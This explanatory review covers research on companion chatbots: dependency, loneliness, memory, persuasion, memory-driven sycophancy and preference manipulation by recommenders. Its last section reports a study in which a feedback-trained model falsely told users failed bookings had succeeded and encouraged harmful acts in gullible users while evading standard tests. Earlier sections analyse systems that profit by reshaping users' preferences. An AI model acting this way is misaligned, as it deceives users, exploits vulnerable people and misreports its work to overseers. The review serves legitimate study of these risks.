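Averages can hide a minority who are developing problems, so Kirk and colleagues fitted two trend lines for each participant, one for liking (how likeable and engaging they found the chatbot) and one for wanting (their sadness at the end of each week). Both lines rose for 45.2% of participants and both fell for 18.1%. Liking rose while wanting fell for 13.8%. Wanting rose while liking fell for the remaining 23.0%, a pattern the researchers describe as a sign of dependency forming.

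That 23% includes people who spent the month debating policy with a cold chatbot, so it doesn't measure how many people warm chatbots harmed. For that, the researchers compared the warm and cold groups and found an odds ratio of 1.28. An odds ratio is one group's odds of an outcome divided by the other's, and the odds are the probability that the outcome happens divided by the probability that it doesn't.

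Converting this into numbers of people requires a base rate, the share of the cold group with the dependency profile. A base rate of about 21% fits the published figures:

- Odds in the cold group: 0.21 ÷ 0.79 = 0.266
- Odds in the warm group: 0.266 × 1.28 = 0.340
- Share of the warm group with the profile: 0.340 ÷ 1.340 = 25.4%
- Extra risk: 25.4% − 21% = 4.4 percentage points
- People exposed for each extra case: 1 ÷ 0.044 = about 23

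Here, an odds ratio of 1.28 means an increase from 21% in the cold group to 25.4%, which is about a fifth more cases, not 28% more. The average of those two percentages is close to the 23.0% found in the whole sample. The number of extra cases depends heavily on the base rate. If only 5% of the cold group had shown the profile, the same odds ratio would have meant one extra case for every 76 people.

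The statistical support for this figure is weak. Kirk and colleagues used a one-sided test, which counts only evidence in the predicted direction, and obtained a p-value of 0.025. A two-sided test would roughly double that to 0.05, the conventional limit for statistical significance. The data are compatible with anything from no extra cases to about one for every 11 or 12 people. One-sided tests are defensible when only one direction matters, but a finding that warm chatbots protect people from dependency would also have mattered.

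A stronger result came from comparing people who discussed emotional topics with a warm chatbot to people who debated policy with a cold one. The odds ratio was 1.70, or one extra case for every 11 people, and the p-value of 0.002 remains small when doubled. Discussing emotional topics with a warm chatbot also resembles real companionship more closely.

The profile may not deserve the name "dependency". It requires only that liking falls and sadness rises, so a person whose ratings each moved by one point gets the same label as someone in real difficulty. When a person's answers are erratic, the statistical model also pulls their trend line toward that of the whole sample, in which sadness was rising. Sadness that something has ended is also an imperfect measure of wanting, since people can be sad at the end of a holiday without feeling compelled to book another.

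The timing of the rise also weakens the claim that wanting built up steadily with use, as a growing dependence would. Wanting was measured only four times, once a week, and most of the rise came in the final week, when participants knew they were about to lose access. In the first three weeks, being sad that the conversations "are finished this week" meant being sad about a weekend without the chatbot, but by the fourth week the conversations were ending altogether. Everyone faced the same ending, so it can't by itself explain why warm chatbots produced more sadness than cold ones.

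The trial also fixed how much people used the chatbot, and paid them £12 an hour plus bonuses for completing each week. Participants therefore could not choose to use it more against their better judgement, so the results do not show that a warm manner causes compulsive use. They do suggest that it makes people sadder to stop and keener on AI companionship, even as its appeal fades.

### Why heavy users fare worse

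Letting people in a trial choose how much they use a chatbot brings their use closer to real habits, but makes the results harder to interpret. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, a collaboration between the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) followed 981 people, who exchanged more than 300,000 messages with a chatbot over four weeks. The researchers assigned participants to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. They measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

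The assigned conditions had no significant effect on any of these outcomes. But regardless of condition, people who used the chatbot more had consistently worse results. Heavy use may harm people, but this finding doesn't establish that it does, because the researchers randomised only the type of chatbot and participants chose how much to use it.

Suppose Maya had taken part and broken up with someone in the second week. She would probably have talked to the chatbot more and felt lonelier, even if the chatbot had no effect on her. Adjusting for how lonely she was at the start would not help, because the break-up came later. Dependence and problematic use had no true starting measurement. According to the companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), the team first measured them at the end of week one, when people had already been using the chatbot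 for several days.

The companion paper also reports that, after adjusting for time spent, people who used voice were less lonely and less dependent than people who used text. That adjustment undoes part of the benefit of random assignment. If an engaging voice leads some people to talk for longer, people in the voice and text groups who talked for the same amount of time are no longer alike in other respects. OpenAI describes the links between heavy use and worse outcomes as correlations, not causes.

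*Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) describes research that followed adults in four English-speaking countries for 12 months. Loneliness seemed to lead people to chatbots for companionship, and this use seemed to make them lonelier over time. Knowing which came first helps establish cause, but something else, such as slowly worsening depression, could still cause both.

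The surest way to settle the question is to assign chatbot use at random, as Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026) did in France for *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, a working paper from the research network CESifo. They asked half of their participants to hold at least one personal conversation a day with any AI tool they liked for 28 days, while the other half carried on as usual. The study included 12,365 adults, according to Osmonbekov (2026) in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*. The people assigned to talk to AI found the conversations pleasant, but became lonelier, less satisfied with life and more depressed in mood, and ate more dinners alone.

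This is the best evidence so far that personal conversations with AI can cause some of the harm seen in heavy users, but it doesn't show that the harm is large. The trial could detect an effect as small as 0.06 standard deviations, according to its plan, *Generative AI Use and Well-Being* (2026). With an effect that small, a random person from the AI group would be lonelier than one from the other group about 52% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference.

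It is also unclear how much of the effect is due to AI. According to the plan, daily conversations might do harm by encouraging people to dwell on their problems or by taking the place of company. The extra dinners eaten alone fit the second possibility. But a daily instruction to discuss personal concerns could make people dwell on them whether they were talking to a chatbot or writing in a diary, and the French trial had no diary group for comparison.

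In a two-week experiment at the University of British Columbia, students either texted a student they didn't know, texted a chatbot or kept a journal. UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) reports that only those who texted another student became less lonely. The chatbot expressed more empathy than the human partners did, but students were more likely to return a person's empathy. Ruo-Ning Li, who led the research, suggests that people may need to give support as well as receive it. After the experiment, the students who had texted a person were the most likely to keep up the routine, followed by the chatbot users and then the journal writers.

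Other experiments have found that chatbots relieve loneliness. De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024) tested 15-minute conversations in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *Can an AI chatbot be your friend?*, talking to a friendly and empathetic chatbot reduced people's loneliness significantly, about as much as talking to a person did. A chatbot that was helpful but not empathetic had a small effect, and a deliberately useless one had none. The benefit recurred when people talked to the friendly chatbot every day for a week.

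These findings conflict less than they seem to, because De Freitas and colleagues mainly measured relief around a conversation, while the French and Canadian researchers asked how people felt after weeks. A chatbot could make someone less lonely for an evening but leave them just as lonely, or slightly more so, by the end of the month. That would also give them a reason to return, because the loneliness it relieves keeps coming back. This explanation is plausible but not established, since no experiment has yet followed the whole cycle in people who choose how much they use a chatbot.

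### What weeks of agreement do to other relationships

A chatbot can also become more appealing if the alternatives become less so. Ibrahim and colleagues examined this in the longest of their five experiments. They assigned 1,364 US adults to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to none. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations over three weeks about personal matters such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The researchers chose situations in which the user might be making a mistake, so that uncritical support could do damage.

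By the end of the study, people with the sycophantic chatbot were nearly as inclined to take a personal problem to it as to close friends and family. Their preference for friends and family was 0.37 points smaller, on a seven-point scale, than that of people with the neutral chatbot (d = 0.19). They were also less satisfied with their social lives, scoring 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70 in the neutral group (d = 0.20). They spent as much time with other people as the neutral group did, so any change was in how they experienced that time.

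The researchers think that people judge their friends against the chatbot. In the neutral group, people felt more understood by the people in their lives than by the chatbot, by 0.56 points. In the sycophantic group the gap was 0.13 points, and this smaller gap statistically accounted for about 41% of the drop in social satisfaction. One of their shorter experiments, with 592 people, fits this explanation. After one conversation with a sycophantic chatbot, people expected it to take more effort to make a friend, partner or relative understand the same problem (d = 0.18). They were also more likely to feel that they had already talked it through enough (d = 0.26). Maya might not call Tom because she no longer feels the need to.

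These effects are small, and the drop in social satisfaction was an exploratory result. Two of the primary outcomes, how understood people felt by other humans and how intellectually humble they were, did not differ between the sycophantic and neutral groups. The 41% figure comes from comparing people's answers, since researchers can't randomly assign how understood a person feels. The case for a shifting standard is promising but needs a second trial.

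The two long trials had different results on whether people feel more understood by a chatbot over time, which matters for the theory of liking and wanting. Kirk and colleagues found that people felt less understood as the weeks went by. In the American trial, Ibrahim and colleagues found that people felt slightly more understood, with the steepest rise in the sycophantic group, while their mood after the conversations stayed flat or slipped. The trials used different models and different questions, and everyone in the American trial was seeking advice, so any of these differences might explain the disagreement. If the American result is more typical, part of the chatbot's appeal grows with use, and people may return because they are getting more of something they value. Memory can't explain that growth, because the chatbot in the American trial started each conversation with no record of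 earlier ones.

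## How much does personalisation itself add?

If people can come to feel more understood by a chatbot with no memory, one that remembers them should have a stronger pull, and many researchers expected this.

One reason is that being known feels much like being understood. According to social penetration theory, which Akbulut and colleagues drew on for the Google DeepMind trial, people grow close by gradually telling each other about more subjects in more intimate detail. If a chatbot remembers Maya from one evening to the next, this process can continue instead of starting over, and she may come to trust the chatbot as she would an old friend.

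Memory also makes it harder to leave. After a year, Maya's chatbot has stored details about Tom, her job and how blunt she likes its replies. If she switched to a rival product, she would have to explain all of this again.

Matching a persuasive message to someone's personality or motives can make it seem more relevant to them, according to research cited in *How topic content shapes LLM personality-tailored persuasion*. Campaigners could rarely afford to profile every voter and write to each one separately. The introduction to *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* points out that language models may remove that limit.

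These expectations are hard to check by observing ordinary users, because people with highly personalised chatbots have usually also used them a lot. Researchers can separate the effects of personalisation from those of heavy use by having everyone use a chatbot equally often and giving only some of them one that stores information from earlier conversations.

### Five days of relationship advice

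Akbulut and colleagues compared two personalised versions of a chatbot with a non-personalised control in a five-day trial of 992 people. Topics included what participants valued in a healthy relationship, how they showed affection and where they needed firmer boundaries. Everyone first filled in a long questionnaire about their life and personality. They were then randomly assigned to a memory version that used daily summaries, a survey version that used a portrait based on the questionnaire, or the control, which had no personal information. Participants rated both personalised versions as much more personalised than the control (d = 0.67 for the memory version and 0.79 for the survey version).

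Participants whose chatbots had memory or a survey portrait of them did not feel closer to the chatbot than the control group did. Closeness rose by 0.15 points a session in all three groups, or about 0.6 points between the first day and the last. Averaged over the week, it was 4.16 in the control group, 4.18 with memory and 4.22 with the survey portrait. The published figures imply a 95% range of roughly −0.23 to +0.28 points for the effect of memory, which rules out an effect as large as the rise over the week but not one of a quarter of a point. Ratings of the chatbot's competence and usefulness also rose each day, at much the same rate in every group. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so some of these rises may come from participants getting used to the daily routine and its questionnaires.

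Personalisation also did not change how deep or intimate people said their conversations were. To measure overreliance, the researchers asked participants for alternative uses of a household object and let them accept suggestions from the AI, some of which were impossible. All three groups accepted about the same number of impossible suggestions.

Two differences did appear in exploratory tests, which the researchers had not planned in advance. They also did not correct for the number of tests they ran, and with so many, a few will look significant by chance. In one, people who had used the memory version accepted on average about half a *plausible* suggestion more than the control group (d = 0.17). Accepting these suggestions was sensible, because participants believed that part of their bonus depended on giving plausible answers, so this difference is weak evidence of overreliance.

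The researchers also counted the personal details that people revealed in their messages. The average count rose by about 0.16 a session in the control group and 0.25 in the memory group. People with the memory version apparently told it more without feeling that the conversations had become more intimate. If that continued for months, the system would have a much fuller record for tailoring its replies, but a five-day trial can't show whether the pattern would last.

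But on the first day, people in both personalised groups were less inclined to take the chatbot's advice than the control group, by 0.34 points with memory and 0.39 with the survey portrait. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that people may resent advice from a stranger who seems to know them already. That could explain the survey group's result, but the memory version had no memories to draw on yet. As the researchers note, both personalised versions had instructions on how to personalise, which the control lacked, and the wording of those instructions may have changed the advice. In the later sessions too, any difference between the groups could come from the memories or from the instructions.

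Only one difference between the groups on a planned outcome remained significant after correction for multiple tests, and it favoured personalisation. At the end of the week, the survey group was more comfortable than the control group asking a human expert for advice (d = 0.29). The researchers speculate that a chatbot working from a questionnaire seems more like a machine and so less like a substitute for a person.

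All nine authors work for Google DeepMind, and Google sells a chatbot with memory on by default, so a finding that personalisation does little suits the company. The researchers registered their main predictions in advance, which limits how far anyone could have steered the results, and they also reported exploratory findings less favourable to Google. The trial had about 330 people per group instead of the planned 380.

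### Four weeks with a chatbot that remembers

The four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues, which varied a chatbot's warmth, is a useful check because it was longer, larger and run mostly by academics and a government institute. The researchers also randomised memory, assigning 999 people to a chatbot with it and 997 to one without. After each conversation, GPT-4o summarised the user's personal details, preferences and emotions, along with the chatbot's advice and statements about itself. The daily summaries were then combined into weekly ones.

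Memory had no detectable effect on how engaging, likeable or helpful people found the chatbot, or on their emotional or social health. It did move their view of the chatbot 3.0 points towards "friend" on a 100-point scale from "more like a tool" to "more like a friend", and it raised their ratings of how conscious AI seems by 4.5 points. A warm manner had much larger effects, moving the same two ratings by 14.5 and 11.0 points.

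People noticed the memory, so the weak results can't be due to their overlooking it. Those whose chatbot had memory gave an average of 83.6 out of 100 when asked whether it seemed to remember previous conversations, compared with 33.0 for those without. But even among people whose chatbot had no memory, the warm versions seemed 13.2 points more personalised than the cold ones, so some of the feeling of being known comes from friendliness, which every user gets.

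Remembered details may also improve answers less than one would think. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people supplied their own ChatGPT questions and a profile of their memories, then compared answers written with and without those memories. The researchers chose pairs in which memory had made a substantial difference. With ordinary instructions, people preferred the answer with memory in 38.7% of comparisons and the one without in 41.9%, and had no preference in the rest. When the researchers told the models to personalise wherever possible, people preferred the answer with memory in 34.6% of comparisons and the one without in 49.3%. With ordinary instructions, people usually preferred Claude Opus 5 with memory but Gemini 3.1 Pro without it.

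These were judgements of single answers, and memory might help more in a long conversation about someone's life. Still, the judgements fit the results of both trials, in which people recognised the personalisation but did not like the chatbot more because of it.

### Do better-aimed arguments persuade more people?

Experiments on whether tailoring makes messages more persuasive seem to have produced conflicting results. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) had ChatGPT write messages matched to people's psychological profiles, including personality traits and political ideology. Across four studies with 1,788 participants, these messages had significantly more influence than non-personalised ones. The topics ranged from consumer products to politics and health.

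*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, published in 2025, reported perhaps the best-known result in favour of tailoring. GPT-4 outperformed human debaters when it had demographic information about its opponent. But that comparison changes both the debater and the information available, so it can't isolate the effect of the information. Comparing GPT-4 with and without the information is a cleaner test. The paper originally reported a significant advantage in that comparison too, with a p-value of 0.04. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues reported in *Author Correction*, in September 2026, that this came from a calculation error and that the correct value is 0.07.

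Giving GPT-4 personal information about its opponents raised its odds of persuading them by an estimated 48.7%, but the 95% range runs from −2.9% to +127.6%. If GPT-4 persuaded half of its opponents without the information, the estimate implies that it would persuade about 60% with it, and the range runs from 49% to 69%. The experiment was too small to show whether the information helped.

Larger studies have found that personalisation adds little or nothing to persuasion. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (2024), GPT-4's political messages changed people's minds, but messages tailored to the reader's demographic attributes were no more persuasive than untailored ones. Using more attributes, or different ones, made no difference. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025)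 tested 19 models on 707 political issues with 76,977 participants. Training a model specifically to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and changing its instructions made it up to 27% more persuasive, while personalisation had only a small effect. The more effective methods worked largely by getting the models to include more information, but they also made the models less accurate.

| Study | Tailored to | Compared with | Result |
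|---|---|---|---|
| Matz and colleagues | Psychological profile | Messages without tailoring | Tailored messages had more influence |
| *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* | Demographic information | Human debaters | GPT-4 with the information did better |
| The same experiment, as corrected by Salvi and colleagues | Demographic information | GPT-4 without the information | No clear difference |
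| *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting* | Demographic attributes | GPT-4 messages without tailoring | No advantage |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Demographics or the person's initial view | The same kind of AI without tailoring | Small effect |

Much of the disagreement comes from comparing personalisation with different alternatives. Its effect appears large when the alternative is a human opponent, but small when it is a capable model making its best general case. The strongest argument for a policy may be strong for nearly everyone, which leaves personalisation little to add.

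The effect of personalisation also depends on the kind of information used. Age, gender and education are a poor guide to what will persuade a particular person, and the 2024 microtargeting paper suggests that GPT-4 may also misjudge what people in narrow demographic groups believe. Personality is a better guide, which may be why Matz and colleagues found a larger effect.

Studies also measure different outcomes. In *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, 1,244 people rated real political advertisements and found them more persuasive when the wording suited their openness to experience. But people can rate an advertisement as persuasive without changing their minds. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) cites conversations about charitable giving in which changing the chatbot's style affected people's trust but did not consistently affect what they gave.

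Maya's chatbot has a year of her worries in her own words, and none of these experiments gave a model comparable information. Hackenburg and Margetts recognised this kind of limitation in their 2024 microtargeting study. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), they agreed with critics that their result did not show personalisation to be ineffective, and said they expected later experiments to find an advantage. The much larger 2025 study did find a small one.

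### Does memory make a chatbot more sycophantic?

Memory could also influence people without any attempt to persuade them, by giving the model information about what they would like to hear. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, using real chat histories from 38 US students. The students used a chatbot for two weeks in place of their usual one, making an average of 90 queries each. The researchers then gave five models ten personal disputes, each ending in some version of "Was I wrong?". The disputes came from Reddit posts whose writers had been judged in the wrong by readers, as in the work of Cheng and colleagues. The researchers counted a reply as sycophantic if it didn't even hint that the user had done anything wrong.

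| Model | Sycophantic replies with no history | Change with the user's full conversations | Change with a memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | No clear change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No clear change | No clear change |

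Surprisingly, a short profile had a much larger effect than the full conversations it summarises. But the profile came with an instruction to personalise the reply, which Jain and colleagues think may matter more than the information. Their other results fit this explanation. How accurately a model had inferred a student's personality made no significant difference, and filling the context with unrelated conversations that revealed nothing about the student raised sycophancy by 15 points in Llama 4 Scout and 9 in Gemini 2.5 Pro. Instructions to personalise can change a system's behaviour before it has any useful information about the user, as they did on the first day of the DeepMind trial.

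A study from Meta, *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), shows that the content of a profile matters too. The researchers gave 14 models a paragraph about a fictional user, followed by a message from that user that called for correction or disagreement. The profile raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by 7.0 percentage points on average, while a profile of a different user in the same format had little effect. The rate rose for every model with the matching profile, but the increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. The increase was smaller when a long technical conversation came between the profile and the message. Each message was written to draw the model into agreeing with that particular user, so the effect on ordinary questions may be smaller.

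The most alarming figure comes from Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PersistBench*. They gave 18 models a set of stored memories, including some of the user's beliefs, and then asked a question that deserved an objective answer. The median model failed on 97% of the questions by deferring to what the user believed. This is not an estimate of how often memory corrupts everyday answers, for several reasons:

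- The researchers used an automated search to find combinations of memories and questions that made models fail, and kept those that also tripped up other models.
- They generated three replies to each question and counted a failure if any one of them was sycophantic. Counting only one reply brings the median down to about 87%.
- In a check on five models, about 30% of the replies still failed with memory switched off.

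Memory clearly did contribute to the failures. When the researchers replaced the memories in a sample of 50 questions with those of another fictional user, failure rates fell to between 6% and 42%, depending on the model. Removing the harm while keeping the benefits of memory was also hard. Passing on only the memories that closely matched the question cut sycophantic failures from 88% to 14%, but the models then missed useful memories in 97% of the cases that needed them.

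Hu, Long and colleagues (2026), in *OP-Bench*, tested six models with and without add-on memory systems. Overall scores were between 26.2% and 61.1% lower with memory, but most of the test concerns other faults, such as bringing up irrelevant facts or repeating the same ones, so this range is a poor measure of sycophancy. For resisting a user's factual mistakes, GPT-4o-mini scored 81 out of 100 without memory and between 38 and 44 with it. Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 89 to between 56 and 62.

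All four teams found that memory can make a model more sycophantic, by almost nothing in some cases and by tens of percentage points in others. Much of that variation comes from the model and the instructions that accompany the memories, so none of these figures can be applied to a particular commercial chatbot. The figures also measure chatbots' replies rather than effects on users. In the trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, weeks of sycophantic conversation had small effects on users, and a memory feature that increased sycophancy might add to them. This link remains untested, because neither the DeepMind trial nor the one by Kirk and colleagues reported whether memory had made its chatbot more agreeable.

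### What a month of paid use can miss

The two trials make it unlikely that memory has a large effect on how new users feel about a chatbot within days or weeks. They are much weaker evidence about someone like Maya, who talks to her chatbot far more. By the last day of the DeepMind trial, the memory version could draw on four earlier conversations, or 60 to 80 minutes of talk. By the end of the longer trial, the chatbot had 19 conversations of five to ten minutes each, about three hours at most, which Maya passes within five evenings.

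The memories were only short written summaries, and the DeepMind team told its models not to speculate beyond what people had shared. Neither chatbot could read a user's email or calendar, and neither team trained a separate version of the model for each person.

Models also fail to use much of what they remember. *Know It, Act on It* (Feng, Ma and Chersoni, 2026) tested whether 16 systems could recall 1,000 preferences of fictional users and whether they acted on them. For example, a system might correctly state that a user has a pollen allergy but ignore it when planning a spring picnic. Even the best systems acted on only about two-thirds of the preferences they could recall, and they did worst on health and therapy. If the chatbots in the trials had the same weakness, the null results partly reflect poor personalisation, and a better system could have a larger effect.

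The comparison groups also had some personalisation, from the current conversation. Someone who spends 15 minutes describing a quarrel with her sister gets advice about her sister whether or not the chatbot remembers earlier days. The trials measured only the added effect of that memory. Neither tested the effect of tailoring within a conversation, which may be large.

The researchers paid people to follow a fixed schedule, so the chatbot's memory could do little to make them return more often. Participants also had no reason to switch to a rival product, so the study could not test whether the effort of starting again keeps people from leaving, which is one of the main reasons to expect memory to matter.

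To measure how much personalisation itself adds to compulsive use, researchers would need to recruit people with years of chat history and switch memory off for a randomly chosen half. Comparing long-term users who keep memory on with those who turn it off would not isolate the effect, because people who value being remembered are more likely to leave it on.

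## How could a system that adapts to a user change what the user wants?

A system that adapts to someone for long enough may change that person, and then adapt to the change. Most of the theory about this loop concerns recommender systems, which choose the videos, posts or products a site shows each user.

Ontañón and Zhu (2021), in *The Personalization Paradox*, imagine that Netflix wrongly concludes that a viewer likes only science fiction. It recommends nothing else, so she watches science fiction, and her viewing history seems to confirm the mistake. Her choices have changed, but her taste may not have, and she might pick a documentary as soon as one appeared. Her taste may also change if Netflix is right about her, because she could tire of all the science fiction it recommends and start wanting documentaries.

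Her taste can also move towards what she watches. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews the psychology behind such changes. After choosing between two options, people often come to value the chosen one more and the rejected one less, mostly when they had no firm preference to begin with. You can't tell from a viewing history whether a viewer had no alternative, always liked science fiction or came to like it, because all three leave the same record.

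A chatbot with memory can form a feedback loop with a single user within days. Suppose Maya says she would rather stay in this Saturday, and the chatbot saves "prefers quiet evenings". When she next asks what to do at the weekend, it suggests a film at home. She agrees, and the saved entry now looks well supported. This can happen without anyone rewarding the chatbot for keeping her at home. Training adds a slower loop, in which the reactions of many users change the weights of the model they all use, and the outcome depends on what the company rewards.

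### Making the user easier to please

A system can increase a user's engagement over months by learning what the user wants, or by changing the user's tastes to ones that are easier to satisfy. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) explains why some tastes are easier to satisfy than others. The site may have more content that suits them, and people with strong tastes engage more than people with weak ones. Engineers don't have to intend to change users' tastes, because a training process that reinforces whatever raises engagement will also reinforce any changes to the user that raise it.

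*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) supports personalisation but concedes that personalised models might gradually move people towards commercially or politically valuable preferences, which it calls "preference laundering".

Carroll and colleagues proposed checking, before anyone uses a recommender, whether it would change what users want. They train a model on logs of what earlier recommenders showed people and what those people chose. The model estimates a user's preferences at the next step. Nobody can observe preferences directly, so they train the model to predict the user's next choice, under an assumed rule for how preferences turn into choices.

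The researchers then simulate users' future choices. The model predicts what a user would pick from the new recommender's list, the researchers add that pick to the user's history, and the model predicts again. They also run the simulation with random content in place of the recommender's choices, to approximate how people would have changed without the system. They call these changes natural preference shifts.

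The last step is to penalise the difference. The researchers represent a user's preferences u and an item x as lists of numbers. Multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding up the results gives the value of the item to that user, written u · x. The difference, averaged over simulated users, is:

difference = Σₜ (uₜ · xₜ − nₜ · xₜ)

Here xₜ is the item the user picks at step t, uₜ is the user's preferences at that point, and nₜ is the preferences the same user would have had without the recommender. The difference is large when people value things they would otherwise not have cared for. The researchers also measure the distance from u₀, the preferences the user started with. Subtracting both distances from engagement is equivalent, after rescaling, to training the recommender to maximise:

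Σₜ (uₜ · xₜ + ν₁ u₀ · xₜ + ν₂ nₜ · xₜ)

The weights ν₁ and ν₂ set how much the unaltered preferences count. The experiments weighted all three terms equally. The table gives the total value of each recommender's picks, averaged over 1,000 simulated runs.

| Recommender | Valued by the user's preferences at the time | Valued by starting preferences | Valued by natural preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
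| Plans one step ahead | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Plans for the long term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Plans for the long term, with the penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender achieved the highest engagement by recommending items that users would have considered worthless under their original preferences. The penalty fixed this but reduced engagement by about 30%. The researchers call that loss slight, but a company that sells advertising might consider it significant.

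All of these users were simulated, and the researchers deliberately gave the recommender an incentive to manipulate them. Users with certain tastes chose less randomly, so the recommender could score higher by moving users towards those tastes. The experiment therefore shows that the method can detect and reduce manipulation, but not that real recommenders manipulate people. The learned model also made large errors. It estimated one unpenalised recommender's total score at 7.17 when the true figure was 3.36, although it still ranked that recommender well below the penalised one. Applying the method to chatbots would raise another problem, because a conversation has no obvious equivalent of a random feed.

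A later paper, *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024), describes the problem in general terms. AI developers usually assume that a person scores outcomes by one fixed rule, the reward function. In this paper, the rule depends on the person's state of mind, θ, which the system's actions can change.

Suppose a system can turn Bob into a believer in conspiracy theories by showing them to him. Bob currently scores being shown one at −100, but once he believes, he scores each further one at +100. Leaving him alone scores 0. If the system keeps showing him conspiracy theories, the running total is −100 after one step, 0 after two and +100 after three. A system that maximises the total of Bob's scores, each given according to what he wants at the time, will therefore convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead. The paper also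 proves that a system that plans far enough ahead will always make an irreversible change to a user's preferences if the average satisfaction available after the change exceeds the best available without it.

Planning less far ahead removes this incentive but can create others. For example, clickbait gets an immediate click but later reduces the user's trust in the site. A system that plans only one step ahead doesn't factor in that loss of trust.

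### How a taste moves, and how long it takes to move back

Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, propose a rule for how a single item changes a person's preferences:

new p = p + η (p · q) q, rescaled to length 1

Here p is the user's preferences, q is the item and η is how impressionable the user is. The user's preferences move towards an item she likes, for which p · q is positive, and away from one she dislikes.

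Each time the system shows the same item, it divides the tangent of the angle between p and q by 1 + η. If η = 0.1 and a user barely likes an item at first, with an angle of 80 degrees and a score of 0.17 out of 1, showing it 30 times reduces the angle to 18 degrees and raises the score to 0.95.

Under this rule, a system can easily please a user by finding something she doesn't dislike and showing it repeatedly, so her high ratings are poor evidence that it had learned her preferences. Dean and Morgenstern therefore study the harder goal of recommending items while leaving preferences roughly where they started. They prove that a system can do this if the starting preferences are known and its library is varied enough for the effects of different items to cancel out. Learning these preferences is difficult because every recommendation that reveals them also shifts them. The rule leaves out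 boredom, which would make a user like repeated items less.

An invented example illustrates what recovery might involve. Let x be Maya's taste for sensational news, from 0 (none) to 1 (nothing else), and let a be how sensational the news she sees is. Her original taste is 0.3. Each day her taste changes by:

0.10 (a − x) + 0.02 (0.3 − x)

The first term moves her taste towards what she sees, and the second moves it back towards her original taste, one-fifth as strongly. If she sees only the most sensational news (a = 1), her taste rises from 0.30 to 0.37 on the first day and covers half of its eventual rise within six days. It settles at 0.88, where the two terms balance.

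If she then stops reading news, only the weaker pull remains. The gap between her taste and 0.3 shrinks by 2% a day, so halving it takes about 34 days.

Now suppose that she resets the system instead. It shows her neutral news (a = 0.5) for a while and then checks her taste. If x is above 0.5, it goes back to a = 1, and otherwise it stays neutral. After t days of neutral news her taste is:

x = 0.467 + 0.417 × 0.88ᵗ

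On day 19 this is 0.503, and on day 20 it is 0.499. If the neutral period lasts 19 days, the system relearns the altered taste from Maya's own choices, even though the reset deleted its record, and within a month she is back at about 0.88. If the period lasts 20 days, she escapes, but only as far as 0.47 while the neutral news continues.

Everything here depends on the pull back to the original taste. Without it, stopping restores nothing.

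| From x = 0.88, Maya sees | Pull back to 0.3? | First day below 0.5 | Where her taste settles |
|---|---|---|---|
| No news | Yes | 53 | 0.30 |
| Neutral news | Yes | 20 | 0.47 |
| No news | No | Never | 0.88 |
| Neutral news | No | Never | 0.50 |

In the last row, her taste approaches 0.5 from above but never crosses it, so the system relearns the altered taste however long the neutral period lasts. Dean and Morgenstern's rule doesn't pull tastes back toward where they started either, because tastes stay the same between recommendations. To find out whether real tastes drift back, researchers need data on people whose exposure changes, as in an experiment that switched users of the social network X between algorithmic and chronological feeds.

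### What happened when models learned from users' feedback

All users share a chatbot's weights, but those weights can encode different behaviour for different kinds of user, so training on users' reactions can produce manipulation aimed at particular people. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, on approval and disapproval from users simulated by other language models. In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs or steal. Even when only 2% of users rewarded encouragement, the model learned to encourage them while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It identified the 2% by hints in their background that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot.

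In another setting, the model had to book tickets with a tool that failed. Admitting the failure annoyed users, so the model learned to report that the booking had succeeded. When the researchers used a second model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data, the lying stopped, but the model began talking users out of their trips. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity missed much of this harmful behaviour. The model's scores were no different after the therapy training in which 2% of users were susceptible.

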